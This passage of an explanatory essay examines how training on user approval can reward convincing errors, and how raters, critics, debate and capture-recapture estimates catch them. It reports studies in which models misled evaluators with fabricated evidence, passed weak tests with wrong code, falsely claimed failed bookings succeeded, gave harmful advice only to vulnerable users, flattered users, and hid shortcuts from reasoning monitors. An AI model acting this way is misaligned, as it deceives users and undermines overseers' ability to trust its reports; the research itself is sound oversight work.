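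Even speed can affect ratings. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), replies that took less than 10 seconds had an average rating of 4.25, compared with 3.98 for those that took more than 30, though the slow replies may have answered harder questions. Highly rated messages were also longer on average (2,123 characters, compared with 1,275 for those with low ratings), but overall, ratings correlated only very weakly with length. Developers who train models on such ratings risk making them more pleasing instead of more accurate, as OpenAI found with a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

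### Votes between two answers

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking. This method avoids some problems of thumbs ratings, since each voter compares two answers to the same question without knowing which companies made the models. But the votes don't record why people preferred an answer, and both answers can be wrong.

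Suppose one answer is correct and the other contains an error but is better written. Voters who notice the error choose the correct answer, and most of the others choose the better-written one. Then

share of votes for the correct answer = n + (1 − n) × (1 − s)

where n is the share of voters who notice the error and s is the share of the remaining voters who prefer the better-written answer. If s is 75% and 53% of voters notice, as lay readers did with GPT-3.5's conspicuous fabrications, the correct answer gets 65% of the votes. If only 29% notice, as with the subtle ones, it gets 47% and loses. Collecting more votes would only make the wrong result more certain.

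Votes often agree with careful checking. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had two experts fact-check pairs of answers from the site. The experts agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. However, the comparisons were between GPT-4 Turbo and much weaker models, whose answers would often have been worse in ways anybody could see. Voters would probably find it harder to choose between two of today's best models on a technical question.

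### What feedback is good for

Users are the best judges of whether a chatbot irritates them or has solved their problem. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" about tone, relevance and conversational flow. The company had concluded that the earlier model's tone could be "cringe" and that it refused too many harmless requests. Users can notice both problems without any expertise.

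Complaints can also help to fix errors. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to score answers that another model had rewritten in response to a complaint. The rewritten answers beat answers written from scratch 19% of the time when the scorer wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such comparisons underrate feedback because AI judges overlook the corrections.

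They tested this on real conversations in which users had objected to an answer. A model revised each answer, once with the objection in view and once without it:

| Model that revised the answer | Dealt with the objection without seeing it | Dealt with it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% |

When only the revision that used the objection dealt with it, an AI judge preferred that revision to the other in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Developers who rely on AI judges may therefore undervalue complaints that contain new information.

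But an answer that satisfies an objection may still be wrong, because the user may be mistaken. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the AI's decisions about which objections the revisions had dealt with. An AI filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest could include requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan, which don't identify an error.

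In a more controlled test, the researchers had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by naming the wrong software library. With feedback, the larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors, up from 86.3% without it, and the smaller model fixed 77.9%, up from 42.7%. The model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always correct, and the test shows only how much a good complaint can help once somebody has noticed the problem.

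With enough users, somebody may notice an error that nearly everyone else misses. Suppose one in 1,000 people who see a particular wrong answer reports it. If 3,000 people see it, the chance of at least one report is about 95%, but if only ten people see it, the chance is about 1%. With enough users, reports therefore have an advantage over voting, where the few people who notice an error are outvoted.

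Developers also have to separate correct complaints from mistaken ones. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and users complain about one in 100 wrong answers and one in 1,000 correct ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the developer gets 50 correct complaints and 95 mistaken ones. Somebody has to check all 145, and the rare complaint about a plausible error may be the hardest to confirm. A dangerous drug combination that only a pharmacist would recognise will go unnoticed unless a pharmacist sees the answer, even if a million other users do.

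## What happens when a model is trained on user approval?

When people don't notice an error, their ratings and complaints can mislead the developer. If the developer also trains a model on that feedback, as in RLHF, the training can reinforce the wrong answers people approved.

### What approval rewards

Suppose raters catch a certain kind of error with probability d, and so approve it with probability 1 − d. They mistakenly reject a correct answer with probability f, and so approve it with probability 1 − f. They approve abstentions with probability a.

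The last column of the table uses the invented reader from earlier, who catches 95% of glaring errors, catches 60% of plausible ones, and rejects 20% of correct answers. The 20% approval rate for abstentions is also invented, but raters tend to mark refusals down heavily.

| What the model does | Approval rate | For the invented reader |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 1 − f | 80% |
| Makes a plausible error | 1 − d | 40% |
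| Abstains | a | 20% |
| Makes a glaring error | 1 − d | 5% |

Training on this reader's approval rewards a model for replacing glaring errors with plausible ones, which wins 35 points more approval. It also rewards replacing an abstention with a plausible guess. If p is the chance that the guess is right, guessing pays when

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × (1 − d) > a

On most tests, a guess with no chance of being right gains nothing, but when a model is trained on approval, even that guess is worth making whenever 1 − d is greater than a.

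The same pressure favours correct answers. Replacing an error with a correct answer raises approval by d − f, which is 75 points for this reader's glaring errors and 40 for the plausible ones. As long as raters reject wrong answers more often than correct ones, correct answers get the most approval. Training should therefore push a model towards convincing errors mainly when it can't find the right answer, or when raters can't tell the right answer from a wrong one.

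A more exact version has to allow for the fact that RLHF usually penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β × approval)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) interprets β as the pressure that training applies: the larger it is, the further the model moves towards outputs with high rewards. The next table shows the effect of β = 5 on two invented questions, one that the model can often answer and one that it has no way to answer.

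| Output | Answerable question, before and after | Unanswerable question, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 40% → 91% | 0% → 0% |
| Plausible error | 20% → 6% | 35% → 65% |
| Glaring error | 20% → 1% | 25% → 8% |
| Abstention | 20% → 2% | 40% → 27% |

Training nearly eliminates errors on the first question. On the second, it raises the share of wrong answers from 60% to 73%, because the model abstains less. The false approval rate also rises, from 25% to 36%, purely because the mix of errors has changed.

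### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in practice. They distinguish three kinds of reward:

- The *oracle reward* is whether the output is really correct, which is what the developer wants.
- The *human reward* is whether a person with limited time judges it correct.
- The *training reward* is an automatic stand-in for human judgement, since asking people about every output would cost too much.

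RLHF directly optimizes the training reward. The researchers hypothesized that a model would learn to exploit weaknesses in that reward, and that human judgment would have the same weaknesses. Human approval would then rise more than correctness.

In the reading task, the model received a question with two possible answers about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose one answer, and argued for it. The researchers trained it in two ways, using either a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments or one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for problems that had an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

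The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators often judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests supplied with each problem. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

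Both tasks used models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, including some who blindly agreed with the model. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

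| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | False approval rate | Share of all verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the first kind of training, the readers made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

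After RLHF, the evaluators were more lenient and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. About half of the reading answers were correct, so the figures for the Chatbot Arena reward imply that readers approved about 65% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones before RLHF, and about 74% and 70% afterwards. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell the two apart, fell from about 0.5 to 0.1, barely above chance. These are rough estimates, because the researchers calculated the false approval rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

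Most evaluators, including 90% of the programmers, made more mistakes after RLHF, and laziness doesn't explain this either. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the outputs changed

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Readers caught this easily, just as people in other experiments caught contradictions more often than missing steps. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before, and afterward it appeared to support the answer. One argument after RLHF included made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access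 publishing, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a reader who looked them up would find them.

The programs changed in a similar way. One problem was to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The program the model wrote before RLHF looked up the customers one and two places ahead of the current one, which fails for people at the front of the queue because the index is out of range. Evaluators often searched for this kind of error first. The program the model wrote after RLHF avoided it and passed all five of an evaluator's tests, but was still wrong.

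Wrong programs also became harder to read after RLHF, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In another example, the program passed all of the evaluator's tests but failed about 73% of the full test set. The program written before RLHF for the same problem failed about 42% of the full set, but it failed the first test the evaluator tried.

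These examples suggest that training removed the signs that had revealed wrong answers. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but measurements of the programs confirm the drop in readability.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward, then had people evaluate the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate increased much less than it had under the other rewards. This suggests that RLHF doesn't necessarily make errors more convincing, and that the effect depends on what it rewards.

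### What the experiment leaves open

Larger models might find correct answers where these small ones gave convincing wrong ones. They might also give more convincing wrong answers, so the size of the models could bias the result in either direction.

The short time limits probably made the errors harder to catch. Most people need well over ten minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so nobody could check an answer against all of it in three minutes. The results apply best to people in a hurry, as many chatbot users are, and may not apply to an expert who can spend an afternoon on an answer.

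A different weakness of the programming experiment is that the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, not for human approval. The tests imitated people's verdicts fairly well, but a real reward model might also have learned to prefer readable code, in which case the programs might not have become so tangled.

The most serious objection comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who set out to build on the experiment. They first reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and got the same pattern, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This made the researchers suspicious, so they examined the original code.

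They found that the code cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the remaining text. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, with none of the story, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but couldn't check whether it was true.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the whole story.

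This matches the derivation's prediction. In the original experiment, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward only how the argument sounded. Once both had the story, the model could find correct answers, and those answers earned more reward. The two studies together are better evidence for this condition than either is alone.

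According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, since human judges often can't check everything either. Real users do ask questions that neither they nor the model can answer. But the 2024 paper didn't mention that the stories had been cut, and a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it has no way to answer.

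The failed replication covered only one of the three set-ups, and nobody repeated the human evaluation. The finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers therefore still stands, but it is now doubtful whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models. In the programming task, the training code cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain those models to test this.

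*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from the evaluator, a 48% increase. In a test where the model advised on products, it also made more unverified claims and more often used *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. This suggests that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but the results don't show how many false answers people accepted.

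### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

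A small example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs reward carries 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.14 points higher overall (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). At 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.02 points higher. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs reward.

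Before the release, the model generally did well on the standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests that OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it, but the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on votes between answers, so it had much the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the figures and released it.

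The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This counts partly against the idea that training on approval produces flaws nobody can see. Within days, the public release exposed a problem that earlier tests had missed. People need no special knowledge to recognise flattery. A single flattering reply may seem pleasant, but someone who gets praise for every idea will probably notice the pattern, and so will people who compare their conversations.

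People need special knowledge to recognise a wrong drug dose, however many of them see it. The quick reaction to GPT-4o therefore suggests that the public can catch changes in a model's manner, but it is weak evidence of whether they would catch an increase in plausible factual errors.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta published a cleaner test of live feedback the same year. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get hearts, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

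They compared three models that differed only in the weight on hearts, giving each at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

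The models learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the reward model scored goodbyes highly. The most heavily trained model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

The derivation assumes that the reward model shares people's blind spots. Here the reward model had a weakness that people don't share, and exploiting it produced a fault that any user could see. Wen and colleagues draw the same distinction, arguing that outputs that fool only the reward model do less harm because people can recognise and reject them. A developer who looks for such faults will also find them more easily than faults that people miss.

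Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals of unsuitable requests, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to preserve these refusals. Users probably give few heart reactions to "I don't know" either, so training on those reactions could also discourage a model from admitting it doesn't know, unless another reward counters this.

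The experiment measured hearts, helpfulness and safety but not factual errors, so it doesn't show whether users received more false answers. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts only alongside other checks, including one for factual accuracy, because hearts mainly reflect a positive tone.

### When admitting a failure earns a thumbs down

Users can also reward an outright falsehood if they can't see what the model has done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on the reactions of simulated users, which were themselves language models. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment, and those critics accept that training on users' feedback can reward misleading them.)

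In one set of conversations, simulated users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. The users tended to react badly when the model reported the error, so during training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would eventually find out, but their thumbs up would already be in the training data.

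The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. The model stopped claiming false bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling after the tool had failed, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The obvious falsehood was no longer rewarded, so training reinforced a tactic that the filter was less likely to catch. In other kinds of conversation, the filter often reduced harmful behaviour, though none of the versions they tried worked best everywhere.

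The model could also learn to mislead only the people who rewarded it. In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made as few as 2% of users give positive feedback when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

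An audit could easily miss this. A random sample of 100 conversations would include only two of the vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of including none. Standard tests might not include anyone like them. Williams and colleagues found that models trained this way scored no worse than the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

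These experiments show what training can produce if users react in the assumed way, but not how often real users react that way. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose situations where they expected trouble. Real people might forgive an assistant that admits a failed booking and gives them a link to the airline. The results also appeared in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those were much smaller than leading commercial models.

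Penalising a model for mentioning a fault can have a similar effect. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised shortcuts the model openly discussed in its reasoning. This raised the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Have checkable answers replaced approval?

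Developers can avoid relying on raters when a computer can check the answer, as it can for many maths problems and programs. This makes d close to 1 for any error the check covers, however plausible the error looks. Models now receive a good deal of such training, but developers seem to have added it to training on approval rather than replacing that training. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists problem-solving and theorem-proving data for reinforcement learning, as well as human preference data. In 2025, OpenAI rewarded both correct answers and answers that users liked.

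No developer seems to have published how much weight it gives each kind of reward, so outsiders can't measure how far rewards for checkable answers have replaced rewards for approval. The balance probably varies by task. A program can check the solution to an equation, but no simple program can decide whether a summary leaves out something important or whether advice about a job offer is sound. Developers have to use human or AI judges for these tasks, and the judges can still approve plausible errors.

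An automatic check can also miss errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to write programs that passed the two simple automatic tests without being correct. Rewarding only programs that passed the full set of tests, 34 on average, worked much better.

Even a perfect check of the final answer may leave the explanation unchecked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, its choices improved, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and readers often said they were unsure. A developer who wants people to recognise the correct answers has to reward good explanations too, and may again need people to judge which ones are good.

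## How can plausible errors be caught and counted?

People catch more plausible errors when they have something to compare an answer with, such as a reliable source or a good critique from another model. These aids take time, and some also make people reject correct answers. Many errors still get through, so developers also need to estimate how many nobody noticed. The standard method underestimates this number when some errors are much harder to see than others.

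### Sources, contradictions and warnings

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to real, mostly accurate sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong | Minutes per question (AI right, AI wrong) |
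|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 1.05, 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 1.08, 1.05 |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 1.24, 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 1.30, 1.44 |

Without explanations or sources, participants rejected 33% of the correct answers and only 22% of the wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more likely. With sources alone, participants rejected 27% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Sources helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, whereas explanations alone made them accept more of both. Sources added about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong.

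Sources alone protected people best from wrong answers, but led them to reject more correct answers than sources with an explanation did. If these effects stayed the same for a more accurate AI, people would make more correct decisions with both whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would be right 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone.

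Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened one ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because people who already had doubts were more likely to click.

Three of the AI's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right 30% of the time after a contradictory explanation and 17% after a consistent one. The researchers suggest that software could highlight contradictions, which might help, since 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. But this can't catch a wrong answer whose explanation is consistent, and highlighting some errors might make the rest look correct.

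In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about a model's limits helps. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Beforehand, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot. This shifted their ratings of individual predictions compared with a group that got little information, but had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system.

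Participants' ratings also didn't get closer to the AI's real accuracy over the 15 cases. Nobody told them which predictions were right, and people in the experiments with a persuasive assistant needed that feedback to adjust. The study measured trust rather than acceptance, so it doesn't show how many correct predictions a warned user would reject.

A model could instead flag particular answers as uncertain, but hedging was a poor guide to errors in the tests described earlier. Those models hedged on 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. If a model that was right 90% of the time hedged at the same rates, a reader who rejected every hedged answer would discard about ten correct answers and avoid two or three wrong ones for every 100 answers the model gave. A reader who checked the hedged answers would lose only time, but about four in five checks would find nothing wrong.

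Software can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance. But people then have to do the task themselves first, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Committing first also gives little protection to people who don't know the subject, such as the students who answered first and then gave way to the persuasive assistant.

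### Critics and debates

People who rate answers for developers can use a second model to look for faults. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

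In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to critique computer code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than unaided people did. When the code contained mistakes that a model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. They invented some bugs too, but people working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

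Newer models still find fault with correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain it and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of wrong programs either way. Some of the "correct" programs had real defects that the official labels missed, so the true false alarm rates are lower. Still, asking reviewers for more detail seems to make them object more often without catching more errors.

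In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and can respond to each other's criticisms. A person or a weaker model then decides who is right. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges when only the debaters could read the passage a question was about. The advantage shrank when judges could read it too, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful evidence.

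Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles, with AI judges that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and debate made no difference. The judges in those pairings also checked less once they had a critique. Further rounds of argument added little to the benefit of a single critique.

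In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group that heard from one adviser defending one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

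The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the percentages imply only 92 judges, so the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Accuracy would also have risen to 50% if people had simply given up a false belief and guessed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment with claims about COVID-19, reports 70.1% accuracy for human judges. Judges also have to read the debates, which in the 2026 experiment ran to as many as 600 words, or two to three minutes per judgement.

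Judges who felt confident after a debate were more often right. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded 72% of them. Debate had mixed results when AI models replaced people as judges. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

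A critic might also stop a model from learning to fool its rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The experiments with human evaluators showed a similar pattern, with convincing wrong answers winning more approval. When they also trained the Google model to criticise its own solutions for the weaker model to see, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%) and stayed there. Training that rewarded correct answers directly reached 77.3% accuracy.

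In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also stops a critic from fully explaining a complicated error.

### Rating an answer after seeing what happened

Some errors that people miss when reading an answer become obvious when they act on it. If a chatbot falsely confirmed a booking, the traveller would rate the chatbot lower after discovering the error at the airport. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting ratings at this later point.

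Researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. Each assistant could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. During training, another model played the customer. One assistant learned from ratings the customer gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings the customer gave after learning more about the simulated purchase. They then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. The benefit score in the table is −1 for buying a product without the feature the shopper needed, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for a suitable product.

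| Results with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A satisfaction survey at the end of the conversation would have shown no real difference between the two assistants, although one left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. That assistant had learned to claim, for example, that televisions had a resolution they lacked.

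This method works when the outcome reveals the mistake. A buyer soon learns what resolution a television has, but someone who repeats an invented date may never find out. Real outcomes can also take months to appear, and a patient may recover despite bad advice. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait. The assistant also can't gain by distorting the simulation, because its output doesn't affect the simulation. But if the simulating model makes the same factual error as the assistant, that error will still get a good rating.

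### Estimating what everyone missed

Developers can also plant errors, as several of the experiments did, to estimate how many real ones reviewers missed. This is called *seeding*. If reviewers find half of the planted errors, they have probably found about half of the real ones:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose a long report contains 44 real errors. Fourteen are glaring, and every reviewer finds them. Thirty are plausible, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding each one. A reviewer then finds 20 errors on average (14 + 0.2 × 30). What the developer concludes depends on which errors it planted:

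| Planted errors | Share the reviewer finds | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|
| All glaring | 100% | 20 |
| Same mix as the real ones | 45% | 44 |
| All as hard to see as the plausible ones | 20% | 100 |

Planted errors therefore need to have the same mix of easy and hard cases as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed a "2.25× speed-up" in a manuscript's introductory text to "2.5×" but left the correct figure in the results. A careful reader can catch this error by comparing the two figures, but that wouldn't work for a number that is wrong throughout.

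One solution is to plant mistakes that people really made. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe how Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 old defects back into each of several software documents before asking professionals to inspect the documents. But someone had eventually found even these defects.

*Capture-recapture* needs no planted errors. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to count fish in a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who used it in 1930 to count waterfowl. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Software engineers have applied the same reasoning to defects since 1992. If one reviewer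 finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂, and m errors are on both lists, then the total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In the report with 44 errors, each reviewer finds 20. Both find all 14 glaring errors, and each of the 30 plausible errors has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of being on both lists, which adds 1.2 to the overlap. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 20 ÷ 15.2, or about 26. Together the reviewers have found about 25 different errors, so the formula implies that only one or two remain, when there are actually about 19.

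The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. When they aren't, both reviewers find the same easy ones, and the large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. If the reviewers work independently and are equally good, the estimate is roughly

N × (average chance of finding an error)² ÷ (average of the squared chances)

The second average is larger than the first term whenever the chances differ, so the estimate is too low. If the report also contained ten errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the estimate would still be 26.

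The developer could apply the formula to each kind of error separately. For the plausible errors, on average each reviewer finds 6 and they share 1.2, which gives the correct estimate of 30. But with so few shared errors, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If each reviewer finds 6 and they share one, the estimate is 36, and if they share two, it is 18. There is a 29% chance that they share none, in which case the formula divides by zero.

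Real reviews show the same shortfall. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two different AI models found 56 and 64 of 150 known errors, and 35 of these were found by both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors. The two reviews together found 85 different errors, so a developer relying on the estimate would think about 17 remained, when 65 did.

AI reviewers make this worse if they share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three AI judges on 84 items that one automated judge had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Using different models helps somewhat. In the earlier example, the two different models found 85 errors between them, while two reviews by the same model found 64.

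Invented errors raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom invent the same one. If each reviewer of the 44-error report also listed five invented errors, the formula would give 25 × 25 ÷ 15.2, or about 41. That is close to the true count only because the invented errors nearly offset the original underestimate.

A developer can't tell from the estimate alone when its assumptions have failed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used a version of the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. When the simulated loss was a fifth higher for the actions that were hardest to see in the remaining log, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so only 19% of the time, even though they were barely wider than before.

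### Combining complaints, audits and checkable tasks

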